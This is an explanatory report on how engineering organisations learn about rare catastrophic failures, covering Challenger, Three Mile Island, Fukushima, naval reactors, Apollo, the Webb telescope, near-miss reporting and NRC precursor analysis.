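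By the end of 1982, NASA had accepted that the second ring might not work once the joint had opened. It reclassified the joint as a part with no backup, whose failure could destroy the vehicle. NASA policy barred the Shuttle from flying with such a part unless managers signed a waiver giving reasons, and they signed one. The National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988) found that these waivers served to justify existing designs, and that engineers put little effort into finding ways to remove the danger.

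In January 1985, after the coldest launch so far, engineers found soot where hot gas had blown past the first ring. That July a Thiokol engineer, Roger Boisjoly, warned his managers in writing that a joint failure could kill the crew. Thiokol set up a team to work on the joint while the Shuttle kept flying.

Freezing weather was forecast the night before Challenger's last launch, and Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the joints were at least about 12°C, their temperature on that earlier cold flight. NASA managers challenged the engineers, and Thiokol's own managers overruled them. The officials who gave final approval did not hear about the dispute. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues say in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that confidence in the second O-ring contributed to the decision, although NASA had formally stopped relying on that ring three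 years earlier.

The engineers' case was also incomplete because they had looked at temperature only for flights with damaged seals, which showed no clear pattern. The presidential commission that investigated the accident added the undamaged flights, using data the engineers already had. It found that every flight with joints below about 18°C had shown damage, compared with fewer than one in five of the warmer flights.

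### Davis-Besse before Three Mile Island

On 24 September 1977, a reactor at Davis-Besse in Ohio went through the first stages of the accident that Three Mile Island would have 18 months later. Babcock & Wilcox had designed both reactors. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. As the pressure fell, water in the reactor boiled, and the steam pushed water up into the tank where operators measured the level. The gauge therefore showed plenty of water while the reactor was losing it, so the operators cut back the emergency pumps. They discovered the open valve after about 20 minutes and closed off the leak. The reactor had been running at only 9% of full power, so its core was unharmed.

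Several people understood what this meant. At Babcock & Wilcox, Joseph Kelly proposed clearer instructions about the pumps in November 1977. In February 1978 his colleague Bert Dunn warned that the same event at full power could well have damaged the fuel. The department that wrote operators' instructions worried that running the pumps for longer might overfill the system. In August it passed the question to another department, whose manager treated it as routine. No new instruction had reached the plants by March 1979.

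Warnings from outside the company were also ineffective. Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, independently worked out that the gauge could mislead operators during a small leak and sent his analysis to the company in 1978. James Creswell, an inspector at the NRC, kept raising concerns about Davis-Besse within the agency. He finally spoke to two of its commissioners on 22 March 1979, six days before the accident.

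At Three Mile Island the operators again cut back the emergency pumps. The presidential commission on the accident concluded that it would have been a minor event if they had left the pumps running. Dunn's warning had stalled between departments because nobody was both responsible for answering it and given a deadline, not because anyone had considered it and decided to accept the risk. Blandford and May note that severe reactor accidents often follow earlier anomalies like the one that prompted Dunn's warning, and that spotting them takes initiative as well as experience.

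### The tsunami estimates before Fukushima

The designers of Fukushima Daiichi planned for a tsunami of about 3 metres, the height of the one that reached that coast after the 1960 earthquake in Chile. They built the first reactors on ground 10 metres above the sea. In 2002 the owner, TEPCO, raised its estimate of the highest wave to 5.7 metres.

That same year, a government panel of earthquake experts warned that a large tsunami could start anywhere along the Japan Trench, including the stretch off Fukushima, where nobody had recorded one. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers modelled such a tsunami and got a wave of up to 15.7 metres at the plant. That July a senior manager, Sakae Muto, decided to ask Japan's civil engineering society to study the method before the company committed to new defences. Meanwhile, geologists were using sand deposits to reconstruct a tsunami that had flooded the region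 in the year 869. One of the geologists raised it at a government review of the plant's safety in 2009.

TEPCO and the regulator also knew from a joint study in 2006 that water above ground level could cut off all power to a reactor. TEPCO reported the 15.7-metre figure to the regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before a wave of about 14 metres flooded the site.

These managers had more reason to hesitate than the ones who approved Challenger's launch. The estimate was uncertain, other methods gave lower wave heights, and a sea wall would have taken years to build. But while they waited for the study, they could have taken cheaper precautions, such as installing watertight doors or putting spare power equipment on higher ground.

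### What an accident adds to a warning

Two Shuttle launches provide the closest thing to a controlled comparison. In October 2002, a piece of foam insulation broke off during the launch of Atlantis and damaged a booster, and NASA did little to follow it up. Three months later, foam hit Columbia and the damage was fatal. Investigators then went through 30,000 documents and recommended 29 changes. In University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), Desai argues that NASA responded differently because it counted the first flight as a success and the second as a failure.

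The loss of Columbia mainly gave people the authority to stop flights, spend money and overrule a schedule, though engineers also learned something about how much damage foam could do. The same is true of Challenger, Three Mile Island and Fukushima, where somebody had described the central danger before the accident. Preparation could in principle supply that authority. An organisation can let its engineers veto a launch, set a deadline for answering safety memos, or require a plant to add protection as soon as a credible estimate of a hazard exceeds what the plant was designed to withstand.

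Other accidents came from dangers that nobody had recognised, such as the Comet's fatigue cracks and Falcon 9's weak struts. Giving engineers more authority would not have helped in either case, but better testing would have. The rivet cracks in the Aloha 737 are more likely to have been a fault that only long service could reveal.

In two of the three cases where people already knew of the danger, operating experience had provided the warning without a disaster. Davis-Besse was an operating reactor, and although a ground test first exposed the problem with the O-ring joint, flights showed the damage it could do. The third warning, the tsunami estimate, came from analysis of events elsewhere and long ago.

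### The hindsight objection

Anyone who knows how an accident happened can search the files and find the memo that predicted it, but the people who received that memo also received many others. The Shuttle flew with hundreds of parts whose failure could destroy it, each with its own waiver, and American nuclear plants sent the NRC thousands of event reports a year. Investigators rarely count the equally alarming warnings that were not followed by an accident. Without that count, we cannot tell whether managers ignored an exceptional warning or chose reasonably among many similar ones.

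The objection is strongest for Fukushima, and judges have disagreed about it. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former TEPCO executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen for failing to prevent the disaster. In 2025 a higher court overturned the order, finding that they could not have foreseen such a large tsunami.

This argument is much weaker for Davis-Besse. Dunn was describing something that had just happened on a reactor of the same design, and the remedy was a clearer instruction to operators. Acting on a hundred such warnings would have been practical even if ninety-nine had proved unnecessary. Challenger is an intermediate case. Redesigning every critical part would have grounded the Shuttle indefinitely, but NASA and Thiokol had already chosen this joint for redesign, and the night before launch the engineers were asking only to wait for warmer weather.

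So people needed to compare the drawbacks of acting on a warning with the harm if it was right, and they could do this without knowing which warning would come true. In at least two of the three cases, the comparison favoured acting.

### Are some accidents unavoidable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that better management could not eliminate accidents in some kinds of system. He developed this view, called normal accident theory, after the Three Mile Island accident. It depends on two properties of a system, interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. Tight coupling means that one event leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. Cars driving bumper to bumper are tightly coupled, and leaving a gap between them loosens the coupling.

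Perrow argued that in a system with both properties, small faults will sooner or later combine into an accident nobody could have predicted. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the design, even if they are rare. Adding backups may not help, since each one makes the system more complicated and encourages people to take more risks. If he is right, learning by doing eventually reaches a limit, because the next accident will be a new combination of faults.

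Researchers including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts replied by studying organisations that did dangerous work with very few accidents, such as air traffic control and aircraft carrier crews. They called these "high-reliability organisations". Such organisations put safety first, looked constantly for small problems, and let people with the relevant expertise make decisions, whatever their rank. On this view, safety depends on habits that people have to keep up every day, so an organisation can lose its safety quickly.

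Leveson and colleagues criticise both Perrow's theory and the high-reliability researchers. Perrow's theory predicts high accident rates for aircraft and nuclear weapons, but airliners are very safe and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. Mining, which he rated as less tightly coupled, has historically been very dangerous. Perrow admitted that he might have judged some systems' coupling partly by how often they failed, which would make the argument circular. The high-reliability researchers had mostly studied systems that were not tightly coupled.

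The history of Davis-Besse also weakens Perrow's case, because it shows that engineers had recognised the central danger in his leading example. His defenders could reply that large organisations will always lose some warnings among the many they receive, which makes such accidents normal in a broader sense. That is plausible, but how an organisation handles warnings is easier to change than how a reactor core behaves.

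Engineers can also choose how tightly coupled to make a system. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft well apart, so a controller who makes a mistake usually has time to correct it. That spacing makes air traffic somewhat less efficient, but it protects against mistakes that nobody has thought of yet, including ones that have never caused an accident.

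## When did dangerous systems work without accidents to learn from?

Engineers can make a new kind of dangerous machine safe without having accidents early on, and American naval reactors are the best-known example. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025), which designs and oversees the reactors, counts more than 7,600 reactor-years up to the end of 2024 without a reactor accident. USS Nautilus, the first nuclear submarine, went to sea in January 1955. The first full-scale American nuclear power station started up almost three years later, so the Navy's designers had very little operating experience to draw on.

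### Naval reactors

Admiral Hyman Rickover, who led the programme for more than 33 years, wanted a power plant to run on land before the same design went to sea. The prototype for Nautilus stood in the Idaho desert, inside a submarine hull set in a 300,000-gallon tank of water. It started up in March 1953, 22 months before Nautilus sailed.

That June, the crew ran the prototype at full power for 96 hours to simulate crossing the Atlantic underwater. Idaho National Laboratory's *Proving the Principle* describes how a condenser tube began to leak after 60 hours. The control for a steam generator then failed, the water level dropped and the reactor's power became erratic. While people argued about whether to shut down the reactor, the crew halved the power and restored the water level. The same faults would have been far more dangerous in a submerged submarine.

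Another fault appeared during Nautilus's dockside trials. A steam pipe outside the reactor burst because the shipbuilder had mixed weak welded pipe with the seamless pipe the design required. According to TIME's *Armed Forces*, the builder had made the same mistake on the second nuclear submarine, Seawolf.

Seawolf's reactor used liquid sodium as its coolant because the Navy was developing two designs at once. The steam generators of its land prototype developed worrying leaks in July 1955, the month of Seawolf's launch, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Seawolf Tries Sodium*. By then it was too late for the prototype to change the choice of reactor. The Navy ran the sodium plant at sea for almost two years and then replaced it with a water-cooled one like that of Nautilus, which it could do easily because it had paid for both designs.

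*Statement of Admiral H. G. Rickover, USN* (Rickover, 1979) explained his other rules to Congress two months after Three Mile Island. His designers planned for the worst credible conditions rather than average or probable ones. They kept systems simple, and stable enough that operators did not have to react immediately to sudden changes. Operators trained for a year before joining their first ship, partly on a working prototype. Captains wrote to Rickover personally about problems, and engineers applied what they learned on one plant to all the others.

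Planning for the worst credible accident cannot by itself explain the Navy's safety record, because civil regulators required it too. Rickover's rules on training and sharing fault reports are closer to what was missing at Three Mile Island.

The Navy therefore learned by doing, but from minor faults and uneventful service rather than from reactor accidents. It still examines used reactor cores to compare their performance with the designers' predictions, according to the programme's current director (Houston, 2026, *Statement of Admiral William Houston*).

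With no accidents in the Navy's 7,600 reactor-years, we can be 95% confident that its true accident rate is below about one in 2,500 reactor-years. That limit is no better than many estimates for civil reactors. The Navy's early record is more impressive. Civil reactors had about one core melt every 560 reactor-years up to 1989. At that rate, the Navy would have had an average of about three in the 1,800 reactor-years it had accumulated by 1979, and the chance of having none would have been about 4%.

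### USS Thresher and SUBSAFE

The Navy has lost two nuclear submarines, although it does not count either as a reactor accident. USS Thresher sank in April 1963 with 129 people on board. *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender, 2026) places the wreck 200 miles southeast of Maine, under about 2,600 metres of water.

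The Navy's court of inquiry concluded that a pipe had probably burst in the engine room and sprayed seawater over electrical equipment, which made the reactor shut down. Thresher lost propulsion and could not force enough water out of its ballast tanks to surface. If this is right, the reactor's protective shutdown worked as its designers intended but helped to sink the submarine, a contribution that a count of reactor accidents does not include.

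The suspected weakness was in the brazed joints of the seawater pipes. During Thresher's last overhaul, the shipyard had tested 145 of these joints with ultrasound and found about 14% below standard. It did not test the rest of the roughly 3,000 joints. At the same rate, about 400 of the untested joints would have been substandard. The boundary of the reactor system, by contrast, was all welded.

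Within months the Navy set up a programme called SUBSAFE. It covers every part that keeps the sea out or helps a submarine to surface in an emergency. For each part, the builder must produce physical evidence, such as test results and material records, that it meets its specification. Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, or one every three years. Since then it has lost only USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968 and did not have full SUBSAFE certification. Nobody has established why it sank.

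Thresher's reactor and seawater pipes belonged to the same navy and went to sea with the same crew. Rickover's office had shown for a decade how to prepare a dangerous system, but it had authority only over the power plant. The shipyard already knew how to find bad pipe joints, yet the rest of the submarine got comparable treatment only after 129 people had died.

### Apollo

Early in the Apollo programme, a calculation put the chance of landing astronauts on the Moon and bringing them home at less than 5%. NASA then turned away from such estimates, according to a 2001 history of its risk analysis by Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Robin Dillon, and relied on listing what could fail and designing against it.

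Six of the seven attempts to land succeeded. If the chance of success had been 5%, the odds against such a record would have been about ten million to one. The estimate was useless as a forecast, but it may have been a fairer assessment of the equipment at the time, which engineers then spent years improving.

NASA could tolerate many failures as long as nobody was on board. Its first six Ranger probes to the Moon failed, and it lost two of its seven Surveyor landers. Unstable combustion destroyed early versions of the Saturn V rocket's main engine. Engineers set off small bombs inside running engines to disturb the flame, and changed the design until the flame settled by itself.

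The flights then added a few new dangers at a time.

| Flight | Date | Crew | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo 4 | November 1967 | no | first flight of the Saturn V |
| Apollo 5 | January 1968 | no | lunar lander in Earth orbit |
| Apollo 6 | April 1968 | no | second test of the Saturn V |
| Apollo 7 | October 1968 | yes | command module with a crew |
| Apollo 8 | December 1968 | yes | crew on a Saturn V, and in lunar orbit |
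| Apollo 9 | March 1969 | yes | lander with a crew, in Earth orbit |
| Apollo 10 | May 1969 | yes | lander flown to about 15 km above the Moon |
| Apollo 11 | July 1969 | yes | landing |

On Apollo 6, the rocket shook violently, two engines on its second stage shut down early, and the third stage failed to restart. Engineers traced the engine trouble to a thin fuel line that had vibrated until it broke. In ground tests, air had frozen or liquefied on the cold line and damped the vibration, but that could not happen in a vacuum. Like the Comet's designers, they had run a test that made a part look stronger than it was. They found the fault without anyone dying, and the next Saturn V carried three astronauts around the Moon.

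Apollo did have a fatal accident on the ground. In January 1967 a fire killed three astronauts in the Apollo 1 capsule during a launch rehearsal. The cabin held pure oxygen at above atmospheric pressure, and the hatch opened inward, so the crew could not get out. A command module had caught fire in an earlier test with pure oxygen. NASA's *Lessons Learned*, which summarises the study of early mishaps by Barth and colleagues, says the report on that fire was classified, so people without clearance could not read it. After the deaths, NASA redesigned the capsule and flew no astronauts for 20 months. NASA had therefore learned from a fatal accident before Apollo first carried a crew into space.

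The Apollo 13 crew nearly died in April 1970, when an oxygen tank exploded on the way to the Moon. Ground equipment had supplied 65 volts to switches made for 28, and the resulting damage led to the explosion. The crew survived by using the lander as a lifeboat. Apollo 8 had gone to the Moon without a lander, and the same explosion on that flight would almost certainly have killed everyone on board.

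NASA flew eleven crewed Apollo missions and lost nobody in space. If each mission had carried a one in ten chance of losing its crew, there would still have been a 31% chance of losing none. The landings show that careful preparation can make something extremely difficult work at the first attempt, but eleven missions are too few to establish that the flights were safe.

### The James Webb telescope

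Astronauts had rescued earlier spacecraft from faults that preparation missed. During the launch of the Skylab space station in 1973, the air flow tore off a shield and damaged a solar array. According to NASA, experienced engineers had reviewed the design thoroughly without finding the problem. The first crew repaired enough of the damage to live aboard the station. The Hubble telescope reached orbit in 1990 with a slightly misshapen mirror, and astronauts fitted corrective optics three years later.

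Nobody could do this for the James Webb Space Telescope, which works about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, four times as far as the Moon. It was too wide for its rocket, so it had to unfold in space. Engineers counted 344 single points of failure, items with no backup whose failure could end the mission. About 80% of them involved the unfolding.

If each of the 344 had worked 999 times out of 1,000, independently of the others, the telescope would have had a 71% chance of success. For a 95% chance, each could fail no more than about once in 6,700 tries. Demonstrating this for a single item would take about 20,000 tests without a failure, so the engineers had to rely on wide margins, close inspection and rehearsals of the whole sequence.

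The rehearsals repeatedly went wrong. The sunshield, five thin sheets the size of a tennis court, tore during a practice unfolding in 2017. The next year, screws and washers came loose from its cover in a test that imitated the noise of a launch. Technicians had also damaged thruster valves by cleaning them with the wrong solvent. Engineers repaired the damage and repeated the tests. They unfolded the sunshield on the ground for the last time in December 2020.

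In 2018 an independent review board found that a few such human errors had cost about $600 million and delayed the telescope by 18 months. In the late 1990s, NASA had hoped to launch it in 2007 for about $1 billion. It launched in December 2021 and cost about $10 billion. The overruns took money from other missions, and astronomers waited 14 more years for a telescope that has worked extremely well.

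Webb also benefited from learning by doing on other projects. Its rocket, the Ariane 5, had failed on its first flight in 1996 but had flown more than 100 times by 2021. A simple test had shown the flaw in Hubble's mirror, but Hubble's makers dismissed the result because they trusted a more precise instrument, which turned out to be wrongly assembled. Webb's engineers kept their telescope in a giant vacuum chamber for about three months, where they cooled it and checked its optics.

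Even so, they underestimated the danger from meteoroids. In May 2022 a tiny one hit a mirror segment harder than their models had predicted. The damage hardly affected the images, and NASA now points the telescope away from the direction most such impacts come from when it can.

### The lunar quarantine

A failure of the Webb telescope would have wasted $10 billion, but Apollo raised the possibility of irreversible harm. *Moon Rocks and Moon Germs* (Carter, 2001) recounts that in 1962 the astronomer Carl Sagan warned of a remote possibility that lunar explorers would bring back organisms that could destroy life on Earth. An investigation could not have removed such an organism once it had spread through the oceans.

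NASA took the warning seriously enough to set up a committee with other agencies and build a special laboratory in Houston, both described in *When Biospheres Collide* (2015), NASA's history of efforts to stop spacecraft from carrying life between worlds. The Apollo 11 astronauts spent three weeks in isolation, while scientists exposed animals and plants to lunar dust and watched for signs of disease. Nothing dangerous appeared, and NASA dropped the quarantine after Apollo 14.

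Dagomar Degroot, an environmental historian at Georgetown University, found that containment failed at almost every stage of the Apollo 11 quarantine, which in his words "looked like a success only because it was not needed." IFLScience's *After Returning From the Moon, the Apollo 11 Crew Quarantined* reports that the capsule vented its air as it came down and that recovery workers opened it in the Pacific, so any microbes on board could have escaped into the ocean. Degroot thinks lunar microbes would probably have got out of the Houston laboratory too.

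The risk was the chance that dangerous lunar microbes existed multiplied by the chance that they would escape. If Degroot is right, escape was close to certain, so Earth was safe almost entirely because the Moon had no life. Scientists had thought such life very unlikely, which made the gamble more reasonable but didn't make the quarantine more effective.

The lack of harm was no evidence that the quarantine worked, because it had nothing dangerous to contain. Every naval reactor at sea, by contrast, contained enough radioactive material to cause a disaster, so each safe year was a little evidence that the precautions worked. NASA could have learned more by counting leaks. One way to test a quarantine is to put harmless microbes inside and look for them outside.

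NASA opened the capsule at sea. Keeping the astronauts sealed inside while a ship lifted them out would have contained any microbes better but put them at more risk of an accident. NASA gave more weight to this familiar danger than to the speculative danger to everyone else.

### What the successes had in common

The engineers behind the naval reactors, Apollo and Webb did not know everything that could go wrong, but they understood the physics well enough to calculate how hot a reactor core would get or how much force a hinge would bear. The people who planned the quarantine did not know whether lunar microbes existed, let alone how they would spread or what would kill them.

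The successful programmes could also test their parts separately and then test something close to the complete system. The Navy had the most realistic prototype, a working reactor that crews could subject to the sudden changes it would undergo at sea. Apollo rehearsed everything except the final descent, landing and take-off. Webb's rehearsals were less realistic because its sunshield was designed for weightlessness and engineers had to unfold it in Earth's gravity.

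All three programmes had enough money and authority to stop work and fix the problems they found, but not all of them needed a long time. Rickover got a reactor to sea in less than seven years by building the prototype and the submarine in parallel. He could also refuse to save weight or money by reducing safety. He told Congress that taking 100 tons of shielding out of a typical submarine would make it only 2% lighter but expose the crew to ten times as much radiation.

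Large safety margins gave some protection against faults nobody had predicted. Rickover said he built them in to allow for unknown effects. In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) writes that in 40 years she has never met an engineer who believed everything could be foreseen and prevented.

Rickover would have distrusted a list like this. He complained that people kept asking him for the one trick behind his programme, and told them that each element depended on all the others. The Shuttle's first flight supports his view. Its builders had well-understood physics and a lot of money, but they had checked their model of the pressure wave at booster ignition against data from a much less powerful missile motor, and the actual wave nearly destroyed the orbiter.

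### Why famous successes are a biased sample

People remember these programmes because they worked, but others that attempted much the same thing in the same years failed. In January 1961 a small US Army reactor exploded at the Idaho testing station that also housed the Nautilus prototype, killing its three operators. That July a reactor's cooling system leaked on the Soviet submarine K-19 while it was at sea, and 14 of the crew eventually died from radiation, according to Defense Media Network. The Soviet Union's Moon rocket, the N1, failed on all four of its launches between 1969 and 1972.

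Some of these failures support the explanation for the successes. Soviet engineers never fired the N1's complete first stage on the ground, for example, whereas NASA did fire the Saturn V's. But anyone who knows how the projects turned out can easily find a difference in preparation and call it the cause. Hubble's builders had experience, ample money and years of delay in which to find the fault in its mirror, but they did not find it before launch.

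A fairer sample would include every attempt of a given kind, whether or not it succeeded. The 19 launch systems that Benjamin and colleagues listed come close. Their builders generally understood the physics, tested the engines and spent years on the work, yet about a quarter of the rockets failed on their first launch. Unlike Rickover, they had no way to run the complete machine under realistic conditions before its first flight.

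## What can engineers learn from instead of accidents?

A run of trials without a failure is weak evidence that failures are rare. The 3/n rule for reactors applies to any machine. Suppose a machine fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the others. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3, so the 95% upper limit on p is about 3/n.

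Showing that a machine fails less than once in 10,000 trials therefore takes 30,000 trials without a failure, and showing that it fails less than once in a billion takes 3 billion. For an aircraft system that must average a billion hours between failures, that means testing one unit for 342,000 years, or a thousand units for 342 years. The 114,000 years that Downer cites equals one billion hours, and a system half as reliable as the standard requires would have a 14% chance of running that long without failing. A single failure during the test raises the number of trials needed by 58%.

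A clean record is a poor guide to a future much longer than the record itself. Someone who initially thought every probability of failure equally likely, and then saw n trials succeed, should put the chance that the next n all succeed at only about one half.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this arithmetic to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars had no higher a death rate, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to do this. Showing that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers would take billions of miles.

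Waymo's driverless cars had covered more than 270 million miles by June 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). That is almost the required distance, but the cars have been involved in fatal crashes. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and someone in another car died. If one such death counts against the fleet, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles. The cars' software also changed over that period, so the early miles are evidence about older versions of it.

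Injuries are much more common than deaths, so engineers can measure the injury rate sooner. Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. This is good evidence about injuries, but it is evidence about deaths only if deaths fall along with injuries. With most substitutes for learning from accidents, engineers similarly study something milder or more artificial than the accident they fear, and have to assume that the two are related.

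### Near misses in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had misunderstood the controllers. According to AOPA, an American pilots' association, another airline already knew of a similar near miss and had warned its own pilots but no one else.

NASA has run a national system for reporting aviation incidents since 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics report their mistakes to NASA rather than to the FAA, which could punish them. NASA removes the names before it shares the lessons, and the FAA usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly.

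A near miss can reveal a danger that nobody had imagined. In June 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean. It glided until they restarted, then landed at Jakarta. Downer (2009) recounts in *When Failure is an Option* that investigators soon traced the failures to volcanic ash, which no one had considered. The industry had thought the loss of all four engines so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. Investigators learned about the danger without anyone dying, and they could interview the crew and examine the engines.

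Voluntary reports can't show how common a danger is, because people choose what to report. The magazine Flight Training (2022) makes this point about 50 reports that NASA selected, 17 of which concerned near-collisions in the air. Automatic monitoring avoids this problem. Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015) describes a month of surveillance data from four airports. No aircraft collided on the taxiways, but at John F. Kennedy airport in New York, aircraft came within three seconds of a possible collision 8 times in 148,883 encounters, or about once in 18,600.

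Investigators also need data from uneventful flights to interpret incidents. Flight Safety Foundation's *The Need for Learning From All Operations* (2022) gives the example of two sectors of airspace. In the first, 70% of incidents happen while aircraft are climbing or descending, but aircraft also spend 70% of their time there climbing or descending, so those phases are no more dangerous than level flight. In the second, the figures are 50% of incidents and 10% of the time, which makes an hour of climbing or descending nine times as dangerous as an hour of level flight. The second sector therefore has the bigger problem with climbs and descents, even though they account for a smaller share of its incidents.

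Some near misses leave nothing to record. In *Close Calls*, an LSE review of Carl Macrae's book about airline safety investigators, Downer describes a controller who almost confuses two call signs and never realises how close this came to causing a disaster.

### What a near miss proves

March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991), in *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, asked how organisations can learn from events that hardly ever happen. One way is to study a single event in detail, collecting interpretations from people with different expertise and treating each small decision as something to learn from. Another is to consider events that did not happen, by studying near-accidents or imagining how history would have gone if some detail had been different. They reasoned that chance helps decide which of many possible events occurs, so the one that did occur is only a sample of what the system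 can do.

But people can read the same near miss in opposite ways. A near collision shows both that collisions are a real danger and that pilots can avoid them. NASA took the comforting view when foam hit a booster on Atlantis in 2002, three months before the loss of Columbia.

Engineers can learn from near misses by asking what prevented the accident. For near-collisions in the air, the US Bureau of Transportation Statistics lists an event as critical if the aircraft missed each other by chance, and as potential if they would probably have collided had neither pilot acted. Both are evidence of danger, but a potential event also shows that a safeguard worked once. A single success doesn't show that the safeguard is reliable, because even a safeguard that fails one time in three will usually work.

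Peter Madsen and two colleagues studied airline data from 1990 to 2007, Claims Journal reports. They found that airlines improved after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after those without clear warning signs. If that is right, near misses are least useful for learning about unfamiliar dangers, which are the ones a new technology is most likely to have.

Imagined histories have a similar weakness, because they contain only what somebody thinks is possible. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* does not claim that these methods guarantee valid knowledge or better performance.

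### The nuclear precursor programme

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calculates how likely a near miss was to become a meltdown. Lewis and colleagues had recommended this kind of analysis in their 1978 review, and the NRC set up its precursor programme in the summer of 1979, just after the Three Mile Island accident. The law requires plants to report failures of safety equipment. Analysts then take the plant's event tree, set the probability of whatever went wrong to 1, and keep the usual failure probabilities for everything else.

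The invented reactor from the beginning of this report, with its two backup generators, shows how this works.

| Situation | Grid power lost | Generators both unavailable | Crew fails to restore power | Chance of core damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary year | 0.05 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 1 in 2 million |
| Power lost, both generators in working order | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Power lost, one generator under repair | 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 |

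The two lower rows give conditional probabilities of core damage, given what had already happened. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) generally counts an event as a precursor if this probability is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000. Analysts can also score a fault even if no emergency occurred while it was present. If one generator had been broken unnoticed for a tenth of a year, and the grid had stayed up, the fault would still have added about 5 in a million to the chance of core damage.

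In August 2020, a storm cut all six outside power lines to the Duane Arnold reactor in Iowa. Both diesel generators started and powered the plant until outside power returned about 25 hours later. Debris clogged a strainer in one generator's cooling water supply, but operators bypassed it. Hunter (2021), in *Final ASP Analysis*, treated the loss of power and the clogged strainer as certain and calculated a 1 in 1,250 chance of core damage. In the most likely sequence leading to core damage, both generators fail, then both steam-driven pumps fail, and nobody restores power within half an hour.

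That result depends heavily on portable pumps and generators that American plants bought after Fukushima. Without them, the chance would have been about 1 in 130. Nobody had much data on how reliable this equipment was, so Hunter assumed it was three times as likely to fail as permanent equipment. Assuming it was ten times as likely would have raised the estimate by 57%. The NRC (2021) then passed the findings on in a notice.

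Adding up these probabilities for many events and dividing by the years of operation gives an estimate of how often cores will be damaged. Analysts first did this for 1969 to 1979, using 169 precursors picked from about 19,400 reports. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, reports a result of one case of severe core damage every 430 reactor-years, about 46 times the rate in the Reactor Safety Study. For 1980 and 1981, the estimate was one case every 6,000 reactor-years or so. Sattison attributes the drop to more reliable systems and added protection, but a few very dangerous events dominate such totals, so luck may have played a part.

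Precursors have since become rarer. Hunter (2025), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counts 74 in the ten years to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period. Two account for about 65% of the combined risk, so the number of precursors is a poor measure of the danger. But engineers can use the counts to spot a developing weakness before it causes an accident. Diesel generator failures produced 16 precursors from 2022 to 2024, equal to the highest three-year total on record.

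Analysts cannot score an event that their model cannot represent. In 1990 they identified 28 precursors and set aside another 53 potentially significant events because the events were impractical to analyse or the analysts lacked information about them. Sattison suggests treating a noteworthy event that does not fit the model as a sign that the model may be inadequate.

A score also describes only one event on one day. The stuck valve at Davis-Besse in September 1977 scored 1 in 1,000, the minimum for a significant precursor. That score is reasonable for a reactor at 9% power, but the same fault destroyed the core at Three Mile Island. Sattison would also rank kinds of precursor by how often they occur, which would have drawn attention to relief valves that had already failed 11 times.

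### Prototypes, simulation and small steps

A prototype can expose a fault that nobody anticipated, as the Navy's land-based reactors did. Engineers can also create accident conditions on purpose. In July 1954, at the Idaho testing station, they made a small reactor called BORAX-I run out of control to see what would happen. It exploded with more energy than they had predicted. Nobody was hurt, and they were able to correct their estimate without waiting for an accident.

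Simulation is cheaper and can cover situations too dangerous to stage, but it includes only what engineers put into it. In 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 39 seconds into its flight because its guidance software produced a number too large for the computer to handle. The backup computer ran the same software and shut down for the same reason. The software came from Ariane 4, which had flown a gentler path. Engineers had simulated the whole flight, but with a simulated guidance unit in place of the real one, so the fault could not show up.

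Engineers can make a simulation more realistic by basing it on real accidents, but this requires that the accidents have already happened. In 2021 Waymo's engineers reported that they had reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from around Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the human drivers with their software in simulation. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

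The third option is to expand use in small steps. Until 1985 American rules generally kept twin-engined airliners within an hour's flight of an airport, in case an engine failed. The FAA then allowed two hours, and in 1988 three, for aircraft whose engines had proved reliable in service. To qualify for three hours, engines had to shut down in flight no more than about once in 50,000 hours. At that rate, the chance that either engine shuts down on a ten-hour flight is 1 in 2,500. The chance that the other stops during a three-hour diversion is about 1 in 17,000, so both would fail on about one flight in 42 million.

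Engineers can learn by doing without accidents when regulators count failures of a single engine, which are harmless as long as the other engine keeps running. But the calculation assumes that engines fail independently, and volcanic ash can stop them all. Small steps also help only if people can recover from a failure at the next step.

### The problem of relevance

A test is informative only if it resembles real use in the ways that matter, but engineers run tests partly because they don't yet know what all those ways are. Philosophers call the difficulty of knowing whether a test is similar enough the problem of relevance. Downer argues that a test can differ from real use in endless ways, and that engineers have no rigorous method for checking that none of the differences is important.

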